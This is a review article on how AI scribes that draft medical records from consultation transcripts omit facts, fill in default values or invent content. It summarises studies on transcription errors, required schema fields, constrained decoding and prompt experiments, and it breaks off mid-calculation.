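# Omissions, default values and invented content when language models draft medical records from transcripts

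## From spoken visit to signed record, and three ways the draft can fail

An AI scribe is software that records or receives a clinical conversation or dictation and drafts the medical note from it. A clinician reads the draft, corrects it and accepts it into the patient's record. Clinics adopt these products mainly to reduce typing, because professional rules require a written record and typing it takes clinicians' eyes off the patient. How much typing they save depends on how accurate the draft is. A draft can omit something the patient said, fill in a standard value where nobody gave any information, or describe something that never happened. A note with any of these errors can still look complete, so the clinician reviewing it gets little warning.

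### The steps from speech to record

*For the record*, a research review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the speech. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and labels each stretch with a speaker. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word, turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews the draft. The approved text then goes into the electronic record, often by copy and paste. The same recording can also be used to produce referral letters, letters to patients and clinical codes (standard identifiers that other software can read), according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

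When drafting, the model usually follows a template, a fixed set of headings or fields. A common one is the SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observes or measures), Assessment and Plan. The model's input is typically text: the transcript, its instructions and, in some products, extracts from the patient's existing record. A transcript should contain every word, but much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in the record, so the model has to leave a lot out, and the quality of the draft depends partly on what it omits.

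At sign-off, a clinician reviews the draft and accepts it into the record. NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. The clinician was at the visit, which is an advantage over any later reader. Products differ in how long they keep the audio and the transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Once both are deleted, the note can be checked only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

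The input may be a conversation or a dictation, and a missing topic can mean different things in each. A clinician who dictates speaks alone, in medical language, and has already decided what belongs in the note. If the dictation doesn't mention allergies, the clinician may have asked, heard "no" and left it out. In a recorded conversation, the facts are scattered among questions, half-answers and small talk, and the software selects what to include. If the transcript doesn't mention allergies, it is usually because nobody raised the subject while the microphone was on.

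The output can be free text or structured fields. In free text, a model can leave out a subject or express doubt about it. A structured field takes a single value, often from a fixed list. Developers define these fields in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and their permitted values. They can also mark a field as required, which means the model may not leave it out. If the only permitted values for allergies are "yes" and "none known", neither is accurate for a visit in which nobody mentioned allergies. Usman (2026) found in *PhantomFill* that required fields led most of the models he tested to invent answers.

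### One allergy question, four correct records

A hypothetical example shows how the failures differ. A patient comes in with an infected cut, the doctor plans to prescribe a penicillin-family antibiotic, and the template has a heading for allergies. The visit can go four ways.

| What happens in the visit | Correct entry | A faulty entry | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient recalls a rash after taking penicillin | "Penicillin: rash" | Nothing about allergies | Omission |
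| The patient answers that she has no allergies she knows of | "No known allergies" | Nothing about allergies | Omission |
| Nobody mentions allergies | "[NOT MENTIONED]" | "No known allergies" | Default-filling |
| The doctor asks, and the recording does not catch the answer | "Asked, answer inaudible: confirm with patient" | "Allergic to aspirin" | Hallucination |

An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the transcript that the note leaves out. A patient's "no" to a question counts as such a fact, because the next prescriber will want to know that somebody asked. A hallucination is a statement in the note that the transcript does not support. Default-filling is a kind of hallucination in which the model enters a standard, normal or guessed value in a field for which the transcript has no information. The remedy is a missing-value marker, an explicit entry such as "[NOT MENTIONED]"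 or "unknown" that shows the transcript did not give the information.

"No known allergies" is true in only one of the four visits, but it is the entry that would look least odd in all of them. Most patients have no drug allergy, so a program that always wrote the phrase would usually describe the patient correctly. It would still misreport any visit where nobody asked about allergies, because the phrase implies that someone asked and got an answer. HL7, which publishes widely used standards for exchanging health data, has a set of codes called *List Empty Reasons* for explaining why a list in a record is empty. It defines "nil known" as "a positive statement by a clinical user" after reasonable investigation, and explicitly bars computers from using it as a default when they lack other information. There are separate codes for "not asked" and for "unavailable", which covers cases such as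 an unconscious patient. HL7's *Absent and Unknown Data*, a code list for international patient summaries, also distinguishes "no information about allergies" from "no known allergies".

None of those codes quite fits an answer that the patient gave but the microphone didn't pick up. The clinician may well remember the answer, so a useful entry would prompt a person to supply it. A transcript also can't show that a question was "not asked", because the doctor may have asked it before the recording began. "Not mentioned" is a safer marker for software to use because it describes only the transcript.

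Such mistakes occur in real products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a chest-pain consultation in which an inaudible reply was recorded as a definite aspirin allergy. This error could keep a needed drug from someone having a heart attack. They also found a note that recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer to the allergy question.

What counts as a "hallucination" is less clear than the table suggests. A clinician interviewed for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the draft recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but the paper warns that the same wording can suggest that the clinician assessed a symptom by name when the question was worded differently or never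 asked. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations, which required strict grounding in the source, made no allowance for the inference that is part of clinical reasoning. That criticism is fair for paraphrases and for conclusions a doctor would draw from what was said. It doesn't justify recording "no known allergies" when allergies never came up in the visit, because nothing was said that could support the inference.

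### Errors that enter before the drafting

Some errors are already in the transcript when the drafting model receives it. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured such errors in twelve recorded encounters between third-year medical students and three people trained to play the same patient case. One physician transcribed each recording by hand, listening at least three times, and a second checked the transcript. The researchers compared these reference transcripts with those from NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google tool that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time (May and June 2025).

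In an average visit of about 14 minutes and 2,226 words, NotebookLM dropped 51 words, replaced 22 and inserted 9 that nobody had spoken. Word error rate, the standard measure, is the sum of these three counts divided by the length of the reference text, which here is a little under 4%. That is a good score compared with the rate of around 6% that O'Kane and colleagues give for professional human transcribers, though on different recordings.

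However, word error rate counts every word equally, though some words in a clinical note matter more than others. Nolan and Burke counted 19 errors per visit that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Eight of the 19 involved medical terms, including lisinopril and atorvastatin (common drugs), troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and angina. The researchers told the tool in its prompt what vocabulary to expect, but the errors persisted.

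NotebookLM also lost or replaced 7.2% of the patients' words, mostly by deleting them, compared with 1.9% of the students'. This matters because, although the students did about three-quarters of the talking, the new facts in a history tend to be in the patient's short replies. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often drops or mishears the shortest replies, such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about allergies.

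Even correctly heard words can be attributed to the wrong speaker. In an average visit, NotebookLM mishandled 15 of the 206 changes of speaker and attributed 48 words to the wrong person. About five of the mishandled turns changed the meaning. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how scribes work, describes how a clinician's question can be carried forward as the patient's statement. If "Any reaction to penicillin?" lost its question mark and was labeled as the patient's speech, it could become a reported allergy. The problem gets worse when more people are in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) described drafts that included another person's history, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's.

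Better audio reduces errors considerably. For six of the visits, Nolan and Burke had pairs of people act out the reference transcript near a better-placed microphone. The number of lost or replaced words per visit fell from 71 to 23, and errors that changed meaning fell from 19 to 10. The re-enactments left out overlapping speech, which explains some of the improvement, but after adjusting for overlap the researchers still attributed the larger share to audio quality. Their figures come from one tool, one clinical case and a quiet examination room, so they are a poor guide to how any particular scribe performs in a busy clinic. They may also understate the errors other tools make, because the researchers chose NotebookLM after a trial on two recordings in which its word error rate was 4.0%, compared with 10.4% and 18.5% for the two rival tools.

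Dictation avoids confusion between speakers, but the software can still mishear words. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (2026), which used surgical case reports read aloud by one person, one product transcribed "hypothyroidism" as "hyperthyroidism" and another transcribed "nodal metastasis" as "no metastases". Both errors reverse the finding, yet they are grammatical and medically plausible.

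Only a minority of transcription errors carry over into the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, ran simulated outpatient visits through five products, four of which supplied transcripts. Those transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of these, roughly two or three per visit, reached the note. Presumably many of the rest fell in passages that no note would include, or the drafting model corrected them from context. Comparing the note with the transcript can't reveal the errors that carry over; that takes the audio or the clinician's memory. If the transcript wrongly contains "no metastases" and the note repeats it, the note is faithful to its source and, by the definition above, contains no hallucination.

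### Prefilled normal findings before language models

Default-filling is older than AI scribes. Electronic record systems have long offered templates with a normal examination already written in, so the clinician has to change only what was abnormal. In *When efficiency could compromise accuracy*, the Canadian Medical Protective Association (2026), which advises Canadian doctors on legal risk, warns that templates and auto-inserted fields may enter findings or assessments by default, and that these become part of the clinical and legal record if nobody corrects them. It adds that dictation tools add to the problem when no one reads the final text, that copy and paste can carry the error into later notes, and that trainees may not know when a template has filled something in for them. It tells physicians to treat a template as a starting point, review every automatically generated section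 and carry forward only findings they have reassessed.

It is hard to measure how much notes differ from what happened, because this takes an observer in the room. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) used observers in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, following nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters at two American hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The researchers also made audio recordings and compared what happened with the final signed notes. The physicians believed they were in a time-and-motion study.

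The researchers first looked at the review of systems, a run through symptoms by body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on). The notes documented a median of 14 systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. Part of the gap comes from a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Leaving that phrase out raises the confirmed share to 54.2%. For the physical examination, the researchers considered only entries that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those systems.

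The unsupported entries were concentrated in the parts of the examination least relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm a documented examination of that region in 3 of 55 cases, compared with 27 of 33 for the ears, nose and throat. Doctors seem to have examined the area the patient complained about and filled in the rest with routine wording. American payment rules had rewarded long lists of examination findings since 1995, which gave doctors a reason to keep that wording.

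The study is good evidence that signed notes contained examinations the observers did not see, but weaker evidence about why. It covered only nine trainees from one residency programme, and most of the observers were undergraduates who could have missed a quick manoeuvre. Berdahl and colleagues also did not measure how much of the unsupported text came from templates.

A study by Yadav and colleagues compared examination notes from before and after a switch from paper to electronic records. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government patient-safety site, the electronic notes had more inaccuracies but fewer omissions than the paper notes. A form that supplies text for every heading helps prevent omissions but encourages false entries, and this trade-off existed before language models drafted notes.

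Fox and colleagues found that AI scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone visits, which looks like the same habit. The models may have learned it from decades of prefilled notes, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes a closely analogous problem. Radiologists often write that a finding is "unchanged" after comparing it with an earlier scan. Models trained on these reports without the earlier scans learn to write such comparisons anyway, even for patients who have never had a scan before.

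*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to an experiment. The researchers took 100 hospital summaries that doctors had written for patients and marked every fact that the accompanying notes did not support. Many of these facts were probably true, since the doctors knew things that were not in the notes. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the originals and, separately, on copies with the unsupported facts removed or replaced. Training on the cleaned copies cut unsupported facts from 2.60 to 1.55 per generated summary, without increasing the number of missing key facts. For GPT-4, which was given only five examples in its prompt, using cleaned examples lowered the count from 0.70 to 0.40.

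So models do copy unsupported statements from the examples they see. But each figure comes from 20 summaries, which varied widely, and GPT-4 still produced 0.45 unsupported statements per summary with no examples, so flawed examples in the prompt cannot be the only cause. The experiment also used letters to patients, so it did not directly test the hypothesis about scribes. Doing that would mean training otherwise identical models on notes with and without prefilled normal examinations, then counting the examinations each one invents.

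## Required fields and invented answers

The format of the answer may also cause invented entries. It is easier to test than training data, because a researcher can change only the format and keep the model, input and question the same. Usman did this in July 2026 with thirteen models. None of his inputs was medical, so his results may not hold for clinical records.

### One unanswerable question, three formats

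Usman wrote 40 social-media posts and gave the models each post's like and reply counts (12,400 and 870 in one example) but not the replies. He then asked how people were reacting. The models could not tell from the input, so any description they gave of the reaction was invented.

One format was free text, two to four sentences long. The other two were forms in JSON, a standard text format made of labelled fields. One form let the model enter "insufficient_evidence" or null (no value) in any field. The other required it to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a typical reaction, with no way to report that evidence was lacking. A short program scored the forms, and a language model judged the free text.

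The table gives the percentage of answers that contained an invented reaction. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus on the two forms (53 trials).

| Model | Free text | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
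| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The clearest result came from GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in 1 of 40 free-text answers, in none on the form with escape values, and in all 40 on the form without them. The model evidently detected that the replies were missing, and it almost always reported this when the format allowed it.

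Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but for most of the other models the form explains much less. The last nine rows are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight of those nine invented a reaction in at least 82% of their free-text answers, so the form could not raise the rate much. Sonnet did slightly better with a form than without one. Haiku invented reactions in more than half of its free-text answers but in none of its answers to the strict form, because it explained the problem in prose instead of filling in the form. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Those answers are honest, but software that expects a completed form would treat them as a crash.

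Usman's second set of inputs is closer to an AI scribe's situation. He gave the four commercial models (GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models) 20 customer-support tickets that listed the priority, the call length and the number of earlier contacts, but had "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. On the strict form, GPT-5.5 invented answers most often in the sentiment field, which accepted only values from a fixed list. It chose a sentiment for every ticket, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20 tickets. It never invented a customer quote, because that field took free text and the model could write "no quote available".

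The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format, although Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. A rate measured on one subject may therefore not hold for another, including medicine. When Usman supplied the call transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly.

### How a schema can rule out the honest answer

Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, define a form field in a way that makes the problem easy to see. They work at Hippocratic AI, a company whose software talks to patients by phone. Let V be the set of values that a field permits, and let ⊥ be a special symbol meaning "not filled". The correct entry y then satisfies

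y ∈ V ∪ {⊥}

A schema that permits only V has no correct entry for a visit that gave no information. Here are two versions of a required allergy field, in which "enum" lists the permitted values:

```
Without ⊥:
"drug_allergy": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["yes", "none_known"]}

With ⊥:
"drug_allergy": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["yes", "none_known", "not_mentioned"]}
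```

Adding a value such as "not_mentioned" is the one-line fix that Usman recommends for every required field with a fixed list.

Some software enforces the schema while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that the schema forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. For a field with one token per value, the new probability of a permitted value v is

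P′(v) = P(v) / (sum of P(u) over all u in V)

Suppose a model gives "not mentioned" a probability of 0.90, "none known" 0.08 and "yes" 0.02. The first schema doesn't allow "not mentioned", so the probability of "none known" rises to 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 and that of "yes" to 0.20. The record will most likely read "none known", and readers can't tell that the model originally gave that answer a probability of 0.08.

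Developers sometimes have to make a field required. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which documents a feature that guarantees output in a given schema, tells developers to mark every field as required and to allow null as a value for any field they want to be optional. It also warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

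The symbol for ⊥ must not already mean something else. "No known allergy", for example, belongs in V, and a sample record in HL7's *International Patient Access* gives it its own clinical code. A schema may also need more than one symbol for a missing value. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* lists fifteen codes, but an AI scribe could manage with two, "not mentioned" and "asked, answer unclear". The same choice arises in schemas for nursing records and in free-text notes whose prompt asks for "[NOT MENTIONED]" under an empty heading.

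### When the model ignores the option

An escape value helps only if the model uses it. GPT-5.5 used it in every trial with the posts, Opus in 91%, Haiku in 42% and Sonnet in 10%. Eight of the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials with the option. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, invented one in 60%, compared with 88% in free text, so Usman's statement that all nine ignored the option is a little too strong. Usman also suggests an automatic check that flags required lists without an escape value. Such a check takes little effort and is worth having, but it would pass a form on which six of these models invented an answer every time.

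Usman then reran the test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models, to see whether the earlier failures came from models ignoring a form that was only described in the prompt. The models invented reactions in 98 to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. Across 203 trials, they never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the quotation, but they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this pattern to mean that the models use the option only where doing so has no downside for them. A simpler explanation is that they probably gave the escape value a low probability from the start, since these five models invented reactions in 82 to 100% of their free-text answers. All 12 uses also came from just two of the five models.

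Constrained decoding can also make a model less likely to choose a blank option the schema permits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small Qwen3 models to pick a software tool for a request, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. "None" was always a legal answer. With the smallest model and English requests, limiting a one-line answer to the legal options lowered correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%.

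The effect varied, though. With Korean requests, the same restriction raised the smallest model's correct "None" answers by 19.5 points. Much of the gain in such cases came from turning unreadable output into readable answers. Lee also compared constrained decoding with completely free generation, across three models and two languages. Correct "None" answers fell clearly in four of the six combinations, by as much as 29.5 points, and did not clearly rise in any. These are tiny models doing a non-medical task, but the results show that a developer who adds "not mentioned" to a schema still has to measure how often the model uses it.

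Another remedy is to tell the model directly not to invent answers. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this cut inventions from 39% to 4%. On the form without escape values, it changed nothing for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Opus mostly avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction. Phi-4 had invented an answer every time, but with the instruction it never did, because it entered null in every field even though the form did not allow it. With ten trials per model, these results are only a rough guide. They are also unsurprising, because the form had no place for the statement the models were told to make. A fairer test would combine the instruction with an escape value, as some of the medical studies do.

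### A 134-item form filled from emergency notes

The closest medical parallel is the case report form, a fixed list of items that researchers fill in for each patient in a study. For *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) collected 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin, and clinicians marked each note's answers to a 134-item form. "Unknown" is an allowed answer for every item. A typical note contains answers to only about six items, and a fifth of the notes contain none.

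Accuracy is misleading when so many items are blank. A program that always answers "unknown" is right 96.3% of the time. Kaczmarek and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters about each item separately, and it was right 92.0% of the time. The model scored higher than that program on macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones (0.548 against 0.353, where 1 is perfect).

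The model correctly answered "unknown" for about 94% of the items that had no information. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse in PhantomFill, inventing a reaction every time despite having an escape value. One likely reason for the difference is that most items on the form are unrelated to a given note, whereas a post with 12,400 likes can prompt a guess. But the form is so long that, by the paper's percentages, the model still entered about eight unsupported values per note and only about two correct ones.

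A version of this form for patients with breathlessness became a shared task in 2026, with research teams competing on the same notes. The system in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) first asked a medical model, MedGemma-27B, whether the note contained any information about the item. If the model answered no, the system recorded "unknown"; otherwise it asked for the value. The prompts also told the model not to make assumptions beyond the text, so the study tested, on medical notes, the combination of an instruction and permission to leave an item blank.

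| Version of the system | Macro-F1 | Correct values | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, no examples | 0.330 | 7% | 92% | 0.3% |
| Two questions, no examples | 0.423 | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| One question, ten examples per item | 0.572 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Two questions, ten examples per item | 0.604 | 41% | 45% | 15% |

The percentages in each row add up to about 100 and leave out items that the system correctly marked "unknown". Without the extra question or examples, the model filled in far too many fields, even though "unknown" was an option. Both changes helped, the examples more so, but the share of misses rose from almost nothing to 15%. Sommer and colleagues also struggled to get the model to distinguish conditions ruled out in the note from conditions never mentioned in it. In the allergy field, this is the difference between "none known" and "not mentioned".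 Their final system scored 0.55 on the official test.

*LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) uses the language model only to write a short summary under nine headings, with instructions to include nothing but stated facts. An ordinary program then matches the summary to the form's 134 fields, converts each value to a permitted one and enters "unknown" everywhere else. Because the program always runs the same rules, anyone can trace each entry to a line of the summary.

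The program also filters out weakly supported findings. It accepts "active neoplasia" (a current cancer) only if the summary contains both a cancer term and a sign of activity, such as chemotherapy. Otherwise it could record a diagnosis based on a mention of cancer screening or a relative's cancer. It rejects a finding of arrhythmia if the summary mentions a normal heart rhythm. On 80 development notes, the filters for four such items cut false positives from 46 to 14.

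However, a fixed program can introduce its own errors. One of Zabolotnii's rules infers cardiovascular disease from the patient's treatment, and that item produced 13 false positives in the Italian notes. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of the system's errors to facts that the model left out of its summary. That claim is hard to reconcile with his counts for the English development notes, which show 170 false positives and 128 misses. The system scored 0.63 on the official test, against 0.68 for the winner.

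Newer and larger models still fill in medical fields that should stay blank. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, gave four commercial models a schema and 200 photographs of handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, and ran each model three times per image. Of the fields that were blank on the page, GPT-5.6 left 93% blank and Claude Opus 5 left 79%. That is about 1.4 wrongly filled fields per prescription for GPT-5.6 and 3.9 for Claude Opus 5. Misread handwriting may account for some of these errors.

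### Wrong values, defaults and blanks

A form-filling study can also miscount errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to extract 61 items from the German-language notes of 100 prostate cancer patients. They instructed the model to enter a set default for any item it couldn't find. They then compared the results with a research database that hospital staff had filled in, and sorted each comparison into one of six outcomes.

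| Database | Model | Development (90 patients) | Test (10 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific value | Same value | 75.2% | 79% |
| Specific value | Different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Specific value | Default | 1.5% | 2% |
| Default | Default | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Default | Specific value | 2.1% | 3% |
| Unfilled | Specific value | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The usual summary figure, 83.6% agreement on the development notes, combines the first and fourth rows and does not distinguish among the rest. A different value is a plain error, and a default in place of a known value is an omission. The last two rows look like inventions, but the staff may have left out something that was in the notes.

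Nachbar and colleagues checked this for one item, the date of the patient's ECOG score, which rates how well a patient manages everyday life. In 24 cases, the model supplied a date where the database had none. The notes contained a date in 23 of these cases, so almost none of the entries were invented from nothing. But the model entered the right date in only 14 of those 23, with a wrong date in eight and the default value in one.

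The default date was 1 January 1901, which is a poor marker for a missing value because it is also a valid date. The comparison counted it as a date that the model had found, and other software could use it to calculate how long a patient has been ill. "Not mentioned" would be a better default because it can't be mistaken for a date.

### From written notes to transcripts

All the form-filling studies above start from text that a clinician wrote, which makes the task easier in some ways than drafting from a transcript. The Turin notes average 131 words, compared with 2,226 for the simulated visits that Nolan and Burke recorded. A written "no chest pain" keeps the symptom and the answer together, but a transcript may have the symptom in the doctor's question and a "no" two lines later. A filter that searches for medical terms, like Zabolotnii's, could wrongly count the doctor's question as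 evidence of the symptom, or miss an arrhythmia that a patient describes as "my heart skips".

Mukherjee and colleagues work from transcripts and report that patients answer in fragments, answer before the question comes up, or correct their answers later in the call. Their system fills in the form during the call, then rereads the whole transcript after the call and either settles on a value for each field or marks it as unresolved. For names, medications, dates and other high-stakes fields, it reads the value back to the patient and records it only if the patient confirms it. In two audits of live calls in late 2025, human reviewers corrected 0.12% and 0.17% of fields.

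These are the company's own figures, and they come from a much easier setting than a clinic visit. The software asks scripted questions, so the likely answers are known in advance, and it can ask again when an answer is unclear. If allergies don't come up during a visit, an AI scribe that only listens can't ask about them, so it has to leave the field blank for the clinician to fill in.

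## Eighteen prompt and workflow experiments on consultation notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of getting one model to draft notes from consultation transcripts, and had doctors check the notes sentence by sentence. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a London company that sells an AI scribe, and the first prompts they tested came from its product.

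Each of the 18 experiments used 25 consultations. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock57, a public set of 57 acted-out primary care consultations of about ten minutes each. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, set to make its output as repeatable as possible.

Tortus recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking every sentence of it for hallucinations and every sentence of the transcript for omissions. An error was major if it could change the diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

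### From error rates to errors per note

The abstract gives a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two are not directly comparable because the first is a share of note sentences (191 of 12,999) and the second is a share of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590). Dividing both counts by the 450 notes gives comparable per-note figures.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
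| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Number of major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Omissions are nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although the published rates make them look only a little more than twice as common. The omission rate is calculated per transcript sentence and the hallucination rate per note sentence, and the average transcript has 110 sentences while the average note has 29. Many transcript sentences are greetings, reassurance and small talk that no note should contain. Counting them lowers the omission rate, so it doesn't measure the share of relevant facts missing from the notes.

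The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

One major hallucination was an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had made. Another was "No other significant symptoms" in the note of a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. The major omissions included the fact that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day, and another patient's statement that they had no allergies. The problem that had brought the patient in accounted for 55% of the major omissions, and medical history, medication, allergies, and family or social circumstances accounted for another 35%.

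These averages don't describe any one prompt or product. Experiment 5 alone, a design the company rejected, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison and 25 from another public dataset. The individual experiments are more informative, and the table gives counts for five of them.

| Experiment | Design | Major hallucinations | All hallucinations | Major omissions | All omissions |
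|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Custom template, three style rules | 4 | 9 | 24 | 138 |
| 8 | SOAP template, ten style rules, "unknown" status | 1 | 8 | 10 | 84 |
| 5 | Facts extracted first, then the note | 25 | 54 | 47 | 235 |
| 6 | JSON output, first version | At most 4 | 4 | 61 | 191 |
| 11 | JSON output, fourth version | 2 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

Each row covers 25 notes.

### Longer instructions and fewer omissions

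Asgari and colleagues give the most prominence to their comparison of Experiments 3 and 8. Major hallucinations fell from 4 in Experiment 3 to 1 in Experiment 8, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74. They don't mention minor hallucinations for this comparison in the journal article, but they report in their 2024 preprint that these rose from 5 to 7, so total hallucinations fell only from 9 to 8.

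The researchers credit the improvement to structured prompting, revised style rules and the option to record a status as "unknown". However, the two prompts differ in many other ways. Experiment 3 used a template with headings such as "Sensitive information" and "Actions for referrer/GP", while Experiment 8 used a SOAP template with detailed notes on what belongs under each heading. Unlike the Experiment 8 prompt, the Experiment 3 prompt also included a statement that every decision was "life or death" and an instruction not to link a condition to a cause unless the physician had done so.

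The "unknown" option probably contributed little because it applied only to the problem list, where the model had to label each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. It could stop the model from guessing whether a patient's asthma was still active, but not from making a false entry under allergies or the physical examination.

Experiments 1 and 8 are easier to compare because they used nearly the same SOAP template. Experiment 8 made two main changes: it added the "unknown" status and replaced a single formatting instruction with the list of style rules. Major and minor omissions both fell, but even with the "unknown" option, hallucinations rose slightly, mostly minor ones.

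Several of the style rules require the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, to give the dose, frequency and reason for each medicine, and to preserve quantities. Rules like these give the model a basis for choosing what to keep when it has to shorten 110 sentences to 29. Other rules conflict, since they require the model to be both "ultra-concise" and "highly detailed".

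Tortus added almost the same rules to a second kind of output. Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11 produced notes for EMIS, a record system that many British general practices use. The researchers used function calling, in which the model returns JSON that follows a schema. The model had to divide the consultation into separate problems and fill in a set of fields for each.

The first version, Experiment 6, had no style rules and produced 61 major and 130 minor omissions in 25 notes. Over the next three versions, the researchers added the rules, rewrote the descriptions of some fields, told the model to concentrate on the presenting complaints and restricted it to four headings. By Experiment 11, there were no major omissions and 54 minor ones. The style rules are the change most likely to have helped, because omissions fell when they were added to two quite different formats, although Tortus never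 tested them entirely alone.

The JSON format did not lead to many invented answers. The prompt required the model to fill in every field of the schema but permitted "[NOT MENTIONED]", and even the first version produced only four hallucinations in 25 notes. This fits Usman's finding with GPT-5.5 in PhantomFill that required fields led to invented answers when the form had no value for missing information. The test here was easier in one respect, because fields such as "History" and "Comments" take free text.

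A prompt can also introduce errors through its examples. The prompt for Experiment 2 illustrated the review of systems with the example of a patient with no stiffness or loss of motion in other joints. One of the published examples of hallucinations is a note that reports, under the same heading, no stiffness or loss of motion in the joints. The reviewer objected that the consultation had covered only the neck. The model probably copied the example. If so, the remedy is to describe what belongs under a heading without supplying a plausible finding, or to use an example so artificial that a clinician would notice it if it were copied into a note.

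### What 25 consultations can show

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the prompts in Experiments 3 and 8 were equally prone to major hallucinations, each of the five errors would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time (12 of 32 equally likely arrangements). The published reduction of 75% is therefore very weak evidence that the prompts differ in this respect. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is much harder to explain by chance. The same calculation gives about 2.4%, but it treats omissions as independent, and several may come from one difficult consultation.

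The absence of major omissions in Experiment 11 also needs care. If p is the probability that a note contains at least one, the probability of 25 clean notes in a row is

(1 − p)^25

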